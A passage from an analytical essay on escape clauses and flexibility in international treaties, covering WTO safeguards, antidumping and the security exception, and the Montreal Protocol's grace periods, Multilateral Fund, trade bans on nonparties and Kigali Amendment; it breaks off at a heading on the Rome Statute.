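If the Ottawa Convention had allowed a member under attack to suspend the ban on use until the fighting ended, Ukraine could have used mines without breaching the treaty. The clause could also have imposed conditions, such as reporting every minefield to the other members and clearing it by a fixed date after the war. Ukraine must already record and clear mines under the protocol, but a suspension on agreed terms would have given Ottawa's members a clearer basis for supervising that work.

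The clause would probably not have satisfied Poland or Finland. Both were at peace when they left the treaty, and both wanted to produce and store mines before any attack. A right to use mines in wartime does little for an army that has destroyed its stockpile and cannot buy more. To keep both countries in, the clause would also have had to permit production and stockpiling in peacetime, which would have left little of the ban. The Baltic states are a less certain case, because they might have relied on an ally outside the treaty to supply mines in an emergency.

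Even an escape clause covering only the use of mines would have weakened the ban more than a similar clause weakens a trade treaty. Armies lay mines mostly in war, so an exception for war would cover most of the conduct the treaty is meant to prevent. A mine may also injure a farmer long after the suspension ends, whereas a government can restore a tariff cut the next year. And members would have had to agree on what counts as an attack. UN Geneva records allegations that Cambodia laid antipersonnel mines along its border with Thailand, both members of the convention. With an escape clause, a government in such a dispute could admit to laying mines and argue that the other side had attacked first.

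A wartime clause would most likely have made Ukraine's conduct lawful, failed to keep at least Poland and Finland in the treaty, and encouraged other members to plan for using mines. The drawback of the existing withdrawal rule is that a member cannot leave once it is at war, so a government that fears an invasion has to give notice at least six months before one begins. The five governments left while they still could. Allowing withdrawal during a war would have let them wait, but it would also have released them from the ban when civilians most needed it. States that have left nuclear arms control treaties faced shorter or simpler exit procedures, which made waiting less risky.

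## How escape clauses have worked in trade law

Governments have used the escape clauses in trade agreements thousands of times, whereas nobody can observe how a wartime escape clause would have worked in the Ottawa Convention. Defenders call these clauses safety valves because they let a government under pressure from one struggling industry protect it for a while and keep its other promises. Critics call them loopholes that let governments take back the tariff cuts they agreed to. The GATT, and later the WTO, gave the same members several ways out with very different conditions and consequences, so researchers can make some comparisons between designs.

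### Safeguards

The main escape clause is Article XIX of the GATT. It lets a member suspend its tariff commitment on a product if unforeseen developments cause imports of that product to rise so much that they seriously injure domestic producers or threaten to. Trade lawyers call such a measure a safeguard. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* reproduces the article's text and history.

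Under the original GATT, a country that used a safeguard was expected to compensate the exporting countries, usually by lowering tariffs on other goods. If it did not, they could withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions". Both remedies were meant to match the harm done to the exporting countries. Suppose a safeguard on steel costs a neighbour's exporters $100 million a year. The importing country could cut its tariff on wine by enough to give the neighbour about $100 million in new sales, or the neighbour could raise its own tariffs by enough to cause a similar loss. The Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973), a study by the US executive branch, describes both as ways of restoring a balance of trade advantages.

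American industries had to apply for escape-clause relief under section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974. The US International Trade Commission investigated whether imports had caused serious injury. If it found they had, the president decided whether to grant protection. From 1975 to 1990 there were 92 cases, according to Rosendorff and Milner. Thirteen industries received import relief, and seven more received adjustment assistance, which helps firms and workers without restricting imports.

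Rosendorff and Milner attribute the low success rate to compensation and retaliation, which both hurt some other domestic industry. Presidents therefore tended to refuse relief, and firms learned not to apply. Across the whole GATT, governments invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. This doesn't show that they protected their industries only in rare emergencies, because they had other ways to do so that did less harm to the rest of the domestic economy.

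### Cheaper ways to protect an industry

A foreign firm dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than it charges at home. If the firm charges $500 a tonne for steel at home and $400 abroad, the importing country can add a duty of up to 25 percent, which closes the gap. The country must also show that the imports cause "material" injury to its own producers, which is easier to prove than the "serious" injury that a safeguard requires. It owes no compensation, since in principle it is correcting an unfair practice, and it can apply the duty to exporters from just one country.

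Many firms charge different prices in different markets for ordinary commercial reasons, so dumping is a poor sign of an emergency. The antidumping clause is attractive because it makes protection easier to get than the escape clause does. American firms never averaged more than eleven escape clause filings a year, while their filings against dumping and foreign subsidies averaged 92 a year in the early 1980s. By the time Rosendorff and Milner wrote, governments worldwide had used the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970.

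Governments also pressed exporting countries to limit their own sales, an arrangement called a voluntary export restraint. If a limit on car imports raises the price of a car from $10,000 to $11,000, the foreign manufacturer keeps the extra $1,000, whereas under a tariff the importing government would collect it. Exporters often accepted these restraints because the likely alternative was an antidumping duty. Consumers in the importing country compensated them through higher prices, though few would have known it.

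The Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, was meant to get governments to use the official escape clause again. It banned voluntary export restraints. It also barred exporting countries from retaliating during a safeguard's first three years, provided that imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules. In exchange, governments accepted stricter limits on duration. A safeguard may last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must relax it gradually.

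Another rule bars a government from protecting the same industry again for as long as the last safeguard ran. After a four-year safeguard that ends in 2030, for example, the next could not begin until 2034. Bagwell and his fellow economist Robert Staiger modelled governments whose domestic political pressures are hidden from one another, so that any of them could exaggerate its difficulties to get relief. They found that such a waiting period can make the members better off. A government that uses relief now has less available later, which gives it a reason to wait for a serious case. The waiting period is also easy to observe and requires no money, so it works even for a government that cannot afford compensation.

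Even after these changes, WTO members used antidumping far more often than safeguards. Since 1995, they have opened more than 6,000 antidumping investigations, compared with roughly 400 safeguard investigations. Developing countries went from 3 new antidumping measures in 1990 to 146 in 2002.

Governments had to give up less than before to use a safeguard, but safeguards had also become harder to justify. A safeguard generally has to cover imports from every country, including those the government would rather not offend, and WTO panels have rejected most of the safeguards that other members challenged. The University of Turku's *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* argues that weaker flexibility mechanisms have made it harder to sustain cooperation among the major trading countries, and that governments turned to alternatives with looser requirements. Strict conditions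 can therefore prevent abuse of an escape clause without protecting the treaty, if governments can get the same relief elsewhere.

### Evidence on membership and tariffs

The safety valve argument predicts that governments will impose antidumping duties mainly after imports surge. If the duties were only disguised protection, governments would impose them whenever an industry had enough influence. Bown and Crowley (2013) found support for the safety valve argument in American practice. The United States was more likely to impose antidumping duties or safeguards when imports from a country had recently grown quickly, as an earlier model of trade cooperation had predicted. These measures covered 4 to 6 percent of its imported products in a detailed classification.

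The timing of these duties shows when governments use an escape clause, but not whether they would have joined or cut tariffs without one. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this more directly by comparing states that had a domestic antidumping mechanism with states that did not. Every WTO member has the right to impose antidumping duties, but can use it only with a domestic law and officials to run investigations.

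They examined three outcomes: whether a state joined the WTO, its bound tariffs (the ceilings it promises not to exceed), and its applied tariffs (the rates it actually charges). For example, a country might promise to charge a tariff of no more than 20 percent on shoes, and charge 12 percent.

Kucik and Reinhardt found that states with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter tariff ceilings and to charge lower tariffs. They also found that joining the WTO made states more likely to adopt a mechanism, so they corrected for this by modelling that choice together with the outcomes, and the first result held.

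This is the best direct evidence that an escape clause can increase both participation and depth, but it has the same weakness as the studies of the IMF's Article VIII. A reforming government may pass an antidumping law to calm its manufacturers, join the WTO and cut tariffs, all as parts of one programme. To separate the law's effect from the programme's, the researchers need a factor that affects whether a state passes the law but does not otherwise affect its trade policy. Such factors are hard to find because almost anything that makes a government want an antidumping law also affects its trade policy. The researchers also compare states that can easily use the clause with states that cannot, in a regime where the clause exists for everyone, so their results cannot show how many states would have joined a WTO without antidumping rules.

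Lower tariffs may also exaggerate how open a country is. In *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, Kucik (2010) reports that critics see deeper concessions as partly a shift from tariffs to less visible barriers. For example, a government might cut its general steel tariff from 15 to 5 percent and then impose a 25 percent antidumping duty on its main foreign supplier. Its applied tariff would be lower, but steel from that supplier would face higher duties than before.

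Studies of trade volumes avoid this problem because they count what crosses the border. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2016), in *Does Institutional Design Matter?*, examined preferential trade agreements, in which a few countries give one another better access than they give to others. They estimated how much these agreements added to trade using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Unconstrained escape provisions reduced the benefit of an agreement, but restrictions on their use more than offset this loss. Easy escape may therefore attract members while reducing the trade their membership produces.

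Kucik's dissertation, which covers 330 trade agreements since 1960, helps explain why some governments accept loose clauses anyway. Industries that compete with imports want an easy way to restore protection, while exporters want their foreign markets to stay open. In 1998 Turkey signed agreements with Slovakia and Hungary that both abolished industrial tariffs within three years. The Slovak agreement restricted all the common forms of escape, but the Hungarian one regulated only safeguards and antidumping. Hungary imported $64 million of goods from Turkey that year, compared with $20 million for Slovakia, so Hungarian producers had more reason to want protection. Hungary's economy was also larger than Slovakia's, which gave it more bargaining power. Two agreements are weak evidence, but they fit Kucik's broader finding that the mix of industries in a country strongly predicts how flexible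 its agreements are.

### From paying to proving

Trade practice moved away from the formal model, in which a government compensates other members for relief and nobody has to judge its reasons. Helfer reports that the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found that the number of Article XIX measures grew while compensation and retaliation came to play a trivial role. Members relied instead on what Pelc calls appeals to exception, in which a government claims to meet set criteria and other members can challenge the claim before a WTO panel.

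Pelc's 2016 book *Making and Bending International Rules* offers a reason for the change. Its chapter *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility* argues that the usual explanation of how states design escape clauses conflicts with their domestic reasons for signing trade agreements. Many governments sign partly to resist their own lobbies. If a government can escape whenever it is willing to provide compensation, a strong lobby will press it to do so, particularly when the compensation comes from another industry or the taxpayer. A requirement to prove injury gives the government a reason to refuse. In the book's last chapter, *The Great Recession and Beyond*, Pelc adds that exceptions are designed more for "normalcy" than for exceptional times.

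The American steel safeguard shows how this kind of deterrence works and how slow it is. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many steel products. Other members challenged them, and in November 2003 WTO judges ruled that the United States had not met the conditions. The European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, well before they were due to end.

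The ruling ended the protection, but American steelmakers had already received about 20 months of it. WTO remedies require a government to end a violation but not to repay past losses. A government can therefore gain from making a claim it knows is weak if it needs relief only for about as long as a case takes. A compensation requirement would have made the United States give something up from the start. For short emergencies, judging a government's reasons is a poor substitute for requiring compensation, unless the judge can act quickly.

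### The national security exception

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The member does not have to show injury to an industry or compensate anyone. Article XXI is not strictly an escape clause, because it sets no time limit on the measure, but Gladysz describes it in *The National Security Exception in WTO Law* (2021) as potentially an almost total one. Pelc suggests in *The Twin GATT Exceptions* (2016) that it may be the broadest and least constrained formal exception of its kind.

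Governments rarely used the GATT's security exception for decades. Pinchis-Paulsen, in *The Making of the GATT Security Exception*, quotes an early observation that no member had invoked it over an international emergency in the GATT's first ten years, despite the Korean War and the Suez crisis. In 1975, Sweden notoriously used it to limit shoe imports, arguing that its army would need domestic footwear in a war. Members probably held back because each knew that the others could follow its example. This informal restraint lasted as long as the largest traders valued it.

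The main legal dispute is about who decides whether the conditions are met. The United States maintains that the words "which it considers" leave the whole matter to the state that acts, so a panel can only record that the state has invoked the exception. Other members read the words as applying only to what is necessary, and hold that a panel can examine whether a war or emergency exists.

A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in April 2019. Ukraine had challenged Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Central Asia. Russia, supported by the United States, argued that the panel had no power to review its use of the exception. The panel disagreed. It held that an emergency in international relations must exist objectively and must be something like armed conflict, or a crisis serious enough to raise defence or public order concerns. A state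 may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be plausibly connected to them. Russia won the case because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met this test.

The panel had claimed the power to review security measures without requiring a major power to change anything, but the next large cases required the United States to change its policy. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, including on imports from close allies, and argued that dependence on foreign metal threatened its security. In December 2022, panels ruled in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs. It also appealed to the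 WTO's Appellate Body, and because that body could no longer hear appeals, the appeal kept the rulings from taking effect.

Even people who think the panels should have a test can criticize the one they use. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, object that panels concentrate on when a state may act and give little attention to what it does. A state in a genuine emergency could thus protect industries only loosely connected to the crisis, while a state that really did depend on a rival for a military material would fail the test if there were no emergency, even if its response were narrow.

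Panels would also struggle to tell security measures from protectionist ones by looking at motives. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) argues that trade measures usually come from bargains among domestic groups, in which an industry seeking protection allies with people pursuing some other public goal. Steel producers and defence planners, for example, can support the same tariff for different reasons, so the tariff may have no single purpose for a panel to identify.

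James Bacchus, a former WTO appeals judge, warned in a paper for the Cato Institute that trade could fall into a "black hole" if security claims became normal. Events since 2025 have moved in that direction. In March 2025 the United States ended the country exemptions from its steel tariff and raised its aluminium tariff from 10 to 25 percent. In June it raised both tariffs to 50 percent for most countries, and it used the same security law for tariffs on cars, copper and timber. In May 2025 India notified the WTO that it regarded the metal tariffs as safeguards and intended to retaliate with equivalent duties. The United States replied that they were security measures and that the safeguard rules did not apply. If governments can avoid retaliation under the safeguard rules by calling their tariffs security measures, the threat of retaliation restrains only governments that are unwilling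 to do so.

Under Article XIX, a country that raises a tariff owes its trading partners compensation. In 2025 the European Union, which faced higher American tariffs, instead made a concession itself. It agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods in return for a 15 percent ceiling on American tariffs on most of its exports, including cars.

The strongest legal check on American tariffs came from a domestic court. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an economic emergency law, which the president had used to impose tariffs on almost every country, did not authorise any tariffs. The ruling left the metal tariffs in place because they were imposed under a different law.

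### Price, duration and review

| Provision | Price of using it | Time limit | Who reviews the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT safeguard, before 1995 | Compensation or equivalent retaliation, though both became rare | No fixed limit | Other members, though the user could block a ruling |
| WTO safeguard | Usually no retaliation for three years, then a waiting period before reuse | Four years, or eight with an extension | WTO panels |
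| Antidumping duty | No compensation | Five years, renewable without limit | National authorities, then WTO panels |
| Voluntary export restraint, before 1995 | Higher prices for consumers | Whatever the two governments agreed | Nobody |
| Security exception | None | None | Disputed |

The two forms of safeguard come closest to a safety valve. Under the rules, a government that uses either one must give up something that other members can see, either compensation or the right to protect the same industry again soon. The time limit matters because an industry with permanent protection has little reason to adjust, and because exporters can tolerate a loss more easily if they know when it will end. Antidumping duties also have a formal time limit, but governments can keep renewing them. The evidence on import surges suggests that these duties work partly as a safety valve, but they also work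 partly as ordinary protection.

An outside judge of whether a state meets an escape clause's conditions is most useful when the state gives up nothing to invoke the clause, since weak claims are then harder to discourage. As compensation for safeguards became rare, members came to rely on legal challenges to deter unjustified safeguards. The security exception requires no compensation, so deterring weak claims depends on review, which the state that uses the exception most does not accept. Review was also less effective than the steel case suggests, because the threat of European retaliation backed the judges in that case.

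Whether an escape clause works depends partly on the alternatives to it. Governments compared the safeguard with every other way of protecting an industry and usually chose the least burdensome one they could defend. However carefully drafters set what a state must give up to use the clause, states will leave it unused if the same treaty contains a broad exception that lets them give up nothing, at least if they are powerful enough to ignore the objections.

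## How the Montreal Protocol combined penalties with near-universal membership

The 1987 Montreal Protocol has no equivalent of the security exception in trade law, and it forbids reservations. Yet practically every state belongs to it. The Wikipedia article *Montreal Protocol* counts 197 states and the European Union as parties.

The treaty phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. This ozone filters out harmful ultraviolet light. The chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released, according to a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A state therefore benefits from other states' cuts even if it makes none itself, just as Norland benefits when its neighbours fish less.

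The drafters dealt with this by changing several terms of the joining condition. Poorer states got more time, which lowered their cost of complying (C), and later they got money (A). States that stayed out lost trade with members, which lowered the value of staying out (O).

### Ten more years for developing countries

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets any developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers). During the delay it must stay under that limit. Afterwards it makes its cuts from its average for 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower.

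In 1990 the parties agreed that rich countries would give up CFCs by 2000, and the ten years are counted from that date. They later moved the date up to 1996 but left the deadline for developing countries at 2010, so the actual gap was fourteen years.

The ceiling was generous to large, poor countries, allowing one with a billion people to consume 300,000 tonnes a year. Figures for the 1990s in Down To Earth's *The road ahead* imply that all the countries with a grace period together consumed only about 210,000 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. Consumption in these countries had risen by 54 percent by 1993, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The grace period thus weakened the rule for a time, but it had a fixed end and no country could invoke it again.

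A threshold also gives governments a reason to dispute the data. In 1995 five developing countries were above the threshold and risked losing both the extra time and the aid, as Victor (1996) recounts in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. Kuwait then reported a typographical error in its halon figures, Lebanon challenged the population statistics, and both ended up below the threshold.

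### Tighter limits without new ratification

The parties can use an adjustment to lower the limits on any chemical already in the treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries with a grace period and a majority of the other parties.

Suppose 145 developing countries and 45 others vote. If all 145 developing countries but only 20 of the others support a proposal, it fails despite having 87 percent of the votes. Each group can therefore block the other, but no single state has a veto.

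An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it. It needs no new ratification because each state accepted the procedure when it ratified the protocol. An outvoted state can only comply, breach the rule or leave. It cannot leave during the first four years after the initial limit on CFCs binds it, and after that it must give a year's notice.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A member that does not ratify keeps only its old obligations, but the trade measures apply to each chemical separately, so it counts as a nonparty when others trade in the new chemical.

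### Exemptions that other members must approve

Most of the Montreal Protocol's phase-outs allow "essential" uses, and the one for the pesticide methyl bromide allows "critical" uses. The parties must first agree that a use qualifies and decide how much of the chemical to allow, so a government under pressure from one of its industries can't grant the exemption alone. Under trade law, by contrast, a government can impose a safeguard first and defend it later if another member complains.

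The protocol's text contains other exemptions. Rich countries had to stop consuming hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less harmful substitutes for CFCs, by 2020, but until 2030 they may still use up to 0.5 percent of their original baseline for a few purposes, such as servicing old refrigerators and treating burns. Methyl bromide has a much wider exemption, because its limits exclude any amount used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment.

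Developing countries can also get temporary relief when promised money or technology does not arrive. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply for this reason can notify the other parties. Nobody may then start noncompliance proceedings against it until the parties have met and decided what to do. This relief is the escape option (F) in the joining condition, and it protects a poor state if rich ones break their promise.

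### Paying the extra cost

The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990, must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that comply. For example, if new machinery for a refrigerator factory costs $3 million for a CFC design and $5 million for an ozone-safe one, the fund would cover the $2 million difference. Rich countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions, and both rich and developing countries have seats on its executive committee.

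By the late 1990s the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in over 100 countries, with the most going to China, followed by India. Down To Earth calls the fund pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify, which fits Bernauer and colleagues' finding that aid had a large effect across environmental treaties. The projects were supposed to eliminate about 84,000 weighted tonnes of consumption, at an average of roughly $6,800 a tonne. By the end of 1996 they had eliminated only 20,487 tonnes, about a quarter of that.

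The duty to contribute is vague. Most donors considered it binding, but the United States treated its contributions as voluntary. Victor reports that nobody wanted to settle the question, since a formal dispute might have undone the agreement. In 1995 about 22 percent of the agreed contributions were unpaid, and Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of that.

### Trade measures against nonparties

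Members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from nonparties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The official text, UNEP's *Article 4*, also bans imports from nonparties of listed products that contain these chemicals, and it requires members to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. A state that refused to join would therefore find it harder to sell its chemicals abroad and to buy what its own factories needed.

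A nonparty can avoid the bans by showing that it meets the treaty's standards. By the end of 1995, the treaty's compliance committee had reviewed data from 22 such states and accepted 13. Nonparties face the bans by default, but those that make the cuts can be exempted, which makes the trade measures easier to defend as environmental policy. The exemption could also help a government that is willing to comply but cannot get its legislature to ratify. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, proposed provisions on trade with nonparties to broaden American participation in the climate agreement then under negotiation.

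### How trade measures create a tipping point

In an ordinary free-rider problem, a state gains by staying out of a treaty no matter how many others join. The economist Scott Barrett and his co-authors argue in *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures* (2024) that the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because each new member increased the pressure on the remaining states to join. They see the same mechanism in the equipment rules for oil tankers.

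In a hypothetical example, ten identical states use CFCs. Giving them up costs a state 5 a year and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. Each state also earns 1 a year from trade in the affected goods with each of the other nine. If the treaty bans this trade between members and nonmembers, they earn nothing from it.

| Other states that have joined | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
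|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

Without the ban, a state is always 4 worse off joining than staying out, although all ten would prefer a treaty that includes everyone (14 each) to no treaty (9 each). With the ban, the gain from joining is 2k − 13, where k is the number of other members, so a state is better off joining once seven others have joined. The remaining states then join too, and no member wants to leave.

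At first, however, the ban makes joining less attractive. The first state to join would lose 13 instead of 4, because it would cut itself off from nine trading partners. Drafters can solve this by having the treaty take effect only when eight states have ratified, so that a state loses nothing by ratifying early. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol required eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. Its first import ban began a year after the earliest date it could take effect. The consumption requirement mattered more than the number of ratifications, since eleven small states could not have put much pressure on other states.

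Aid also lowers the tipping point. If each state that joins receives 2 a year, a state gains from joining once six others have joined. With a ban in place, donors need to pay less than the 4 or more that they would otherwise have to offer every state.

Members also lose trade under a ban, so outsiders must believe that members would impose it. In the example, each member loses 1 a year when a single state is outside, but 5 when half of the states are. Outsiders must also need something that members control, which could be advanced computer chips, for example. CFCs suited a trade ban because they were a small group of industrial chemicals, so members could stop trading in them without disrupting much else. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that equally powerful trade restrictions in a broad climate treaty might be neither credible nor legitimate.

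### Evidence from the timing of ratification

If Barrett is right, one state's ratification should have made others ratify sooner. Economists call this strategic complementarity. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) developed a way to test for it using ratification dates. In the model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and membership becomes more valuable over time. Other states' decisions can speed up a government's ratification, as in the ban example, or delay it, as when states free-ride. Wagner used the model to estimate the direction and size of this effect for the Montreal Protocol.

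The dates when states joined are hard to interpret on their own, because many states may join at about the same time for a reason unrelated to one another's decisions. For instance, the creation of the fund in 1990 gave developing countries a new reason to join at about the same time. A model can separate this explanation from the influence of other states' decisions only if its assumptions about how the value of membership changes are roughly right.

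Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's later amendments. A country that trades more has more to lose from exclusion, though governments that open their markets may also be more willing to join treaties in general. Victor attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the combination of the trade measures and the fund. Nearly all of these countries faced both, so it is hard to tell from their membership what either would have achieved alone.

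### Discretion over members that fail to comply

The treaty itself requires the trade ban on nonparties, but penalties for members depend on further political decisions. Under the noncompliance procedure, UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), other parties or the treaty's secretariat can raise a suspected violation, and a state can report itself. A committee of ten parties looks for "an amicable solution" and makes recommendations. The full meeting of the parties may then call for steps to restore compliance. UNEP's *Annex V* lists possible responses, from assistance to cautions to suspending treaty rights, but does not tie any of them to a particular breach.

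Some governments, led by Norway, wanted a tougher procedure. The United States had proposed an elaborate one in 1987 but became less supportive from 1990, partly because it did not want to be found in breach over its payments to the fund. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade measures, could not make reservations and were unsure how they would comply. Victor argues that these strict terms of entry made them wary of strong enforcement. If drafters leave no escape clause in a treaty's obligations, members may therefore demand a way out in the enforcement procedure.

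The committee was most effective when money was at stake. Mauritania had repeatedly failed to report its baseline data, so the committee recommended withdrawing its special status and the aid that came with it. Mauritania sent the data within days. But Victor warns against using this threat often, because a country that lost its aid might return to producing the chemicals outside the treaty.

The first serious cases came in 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland and Bulgaria asked for five more years to give up CFCs. These former communist states were too industrialised to qualify as developing countries, so they had neither the grace period nor access to the Multilateral Fund, and their economies were in upheaval. The committee treated their request as an admission that they would soon be in breach and considered each country separately.

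Poland and Bulgaria still had a chance of meeting the deadline. The committee told the other three to submit plans for returning to compliance. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the treaty, was willing to pay for the work but waited for the committee to approve the plans. Russia had not previously supplied full baseline data, but did so when the committee refused to approve its plan without them.

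The main dispute was over exports. Russia was the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union and hoped to earn hard currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad. The committee proposed restricting exports from all three countries. After negotiations, the parties barred Russia from exporting its chemicals to the rest of the world through other former Soviet republics, but they did not clearly ban direct sales to developing countries for their basic needs. They recorded the decision as a consensus even though Russia dissented.

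Russia ended its CFC production in 2000, after foreign donors had agreed to finance the closure of its plants. It took roughly the five extra years it had asked for, but under supervision and with funding that depended on its progress. An automatic trade penalty in 1996 would have removed some of the income Russia needed for the transition. The penalty might also have cut illegal exports sooner, but only if importing countries had enforced it.

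Self-reporting remains part of the system. In 2025 Israel told the committee that it had consumed 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, above its limit of 1.6, according to UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations*. The committee noted Israel's explanation and that the country was preparing a plan to return to compliance.

### Whether the cuts were deep

High membership would be less impressive if the treaty had required little. Downs and colleagues considered the first cuts shallow, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler supported this view statistically in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997). They studied how far 61 countries reduced CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any reduction. The reductions were broadly consistent with each government acting in its own interest. They concluded that the protocol might be more a symbol than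 a case of real cooperation.

The treaty's early timetable is consistent with this, since the first limit, from July 1989, only froze consumption at its 1986 level. Most OECD members also phased out the principal CFCs, halons or both faster than the treaty required. The selection problem is therefore serious for these rich countries.

A study of the years to 1989 cannot measure the depth of the cuts required later. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. The later adjustments required them to cut it by 75 percent by 1994 and end it by 1996, apart from exempted uses. Suppose a rich country used 100 tonnes in 1986 and would have halved its consumption anyway. The original target would have had no depth for that country, but the revised one would have required it to give up another 50 tonnes.

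Developing countries provide stronger evidence, because their consumption was rising by the time of the 1993 meeting and they still had to end it by 2010. Some of the change would have happened without an obligation, since manufacturers in rich countries were switching to substitutes, but the wider market for substitutes was partly a result of the treaty. The request by Russia and its neighbours for five more years is also evidence against a shallow treaty, because a government doesn't need extra time to do what it already plans to do.

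Smuggling suggests that the limits also affected users in rich countries, since smugglers would have had few customers if everyone had been ready to stop using the chemicals. Victor writes that the phase-out had made some of these chemicals as valuable as illegal drugs, and that American customs officers found new chemicals with papers describing them as recycled. The smuggling shows that the treaty and national rules together were demanding, but not how strict the national rules would have been without the treaty.

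The early cuts by rich countries were therefore probably shallow, while the later obligations were deep for at least the developing and former Soviet states. The former Soviet states met theirs only when they had aid, which suggests how the treaty could be deep without severe penalties. Aid reduced the gain from cheating, so a smaller threat was enough to deter it.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. Barrett had recommended in 2008 that governments split the climate problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases, and the Kigali Amendment does this for one group of gases.

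The Kigali Amendment sets four schedules for reducing HFCs. The limits in the table are percentages of each country's baseline, which combines its average HFC consumption in the years shown with an allowance for HCFCs.

| Group | HFC baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries, including the United States | 2011–2013 | 90 percent from 2019 | 15 percent from 2036 |
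| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 2011–2013 | 95 percent from 2020 | 15 percent from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 100 percent from 2024 | 20 percent from 2045 |
| India and some other developing countries, including Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 100 percent from 2028 | 15 percent from 2047 |

This resembles Gilligan's treaty with separate limits. Russia and its neighbours got a gentler start in advance, instead of having to ask for relief after the rules were in place. But late baselines give governments a reason to delay cutting consumption. If India consumes one more tonne a year from 2024 to 2026, its limit for each year from 2028 to 2031 rises by one tonne.

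Developing countries with very hot climates can get a further exemption for certain types of air conditioning whose substitutes may work less well in extreme heat. To qualify, a country must have averaged at least two months a year, over ten years, with an average peak temperature above 35 degrees Celsius. A government cannot manufacture this condition, as it could a claim that imports have injured an industry, and other parties can easily check it.

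The trade ban on nonparties starts only in 2033, and only if at least 70 parties have ratified the amendment. In the ten-state example, a ban discouraged the first states from joining because they lost their trade with everyone else. The drafters avoided that loss by delaying the ban until membership is broad, and the coming ban still gives governments a reason to join before 2033.

China and India ratified the amendment in 2021 and the United States in 2022, more than ten years before the ban could affect them. They may have been anticipating the ban, but they also had other reasons. The US Congress had passed its own law to phase down HFCs in 2020, so ratification required little beyond what the country had already chosen to do. India's first limit does not apply until 2028, so it is too early to tell whether the amendment will change its consumption.

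## Why the great powers stayed outside the Rome Statute

States outside the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade, whereas those outside the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), risk having their citizens put on trial. The court prosecutes individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has 125 member states (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*), but the United States, China, Russia and India are not among them. France and the United Kingdom joined, although both have permanent seats on the UN Security Council and send troops abroad, so the absence of the other four does not prove that great powers refuse automatic enforcement.

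### Who can start a case, and against whom

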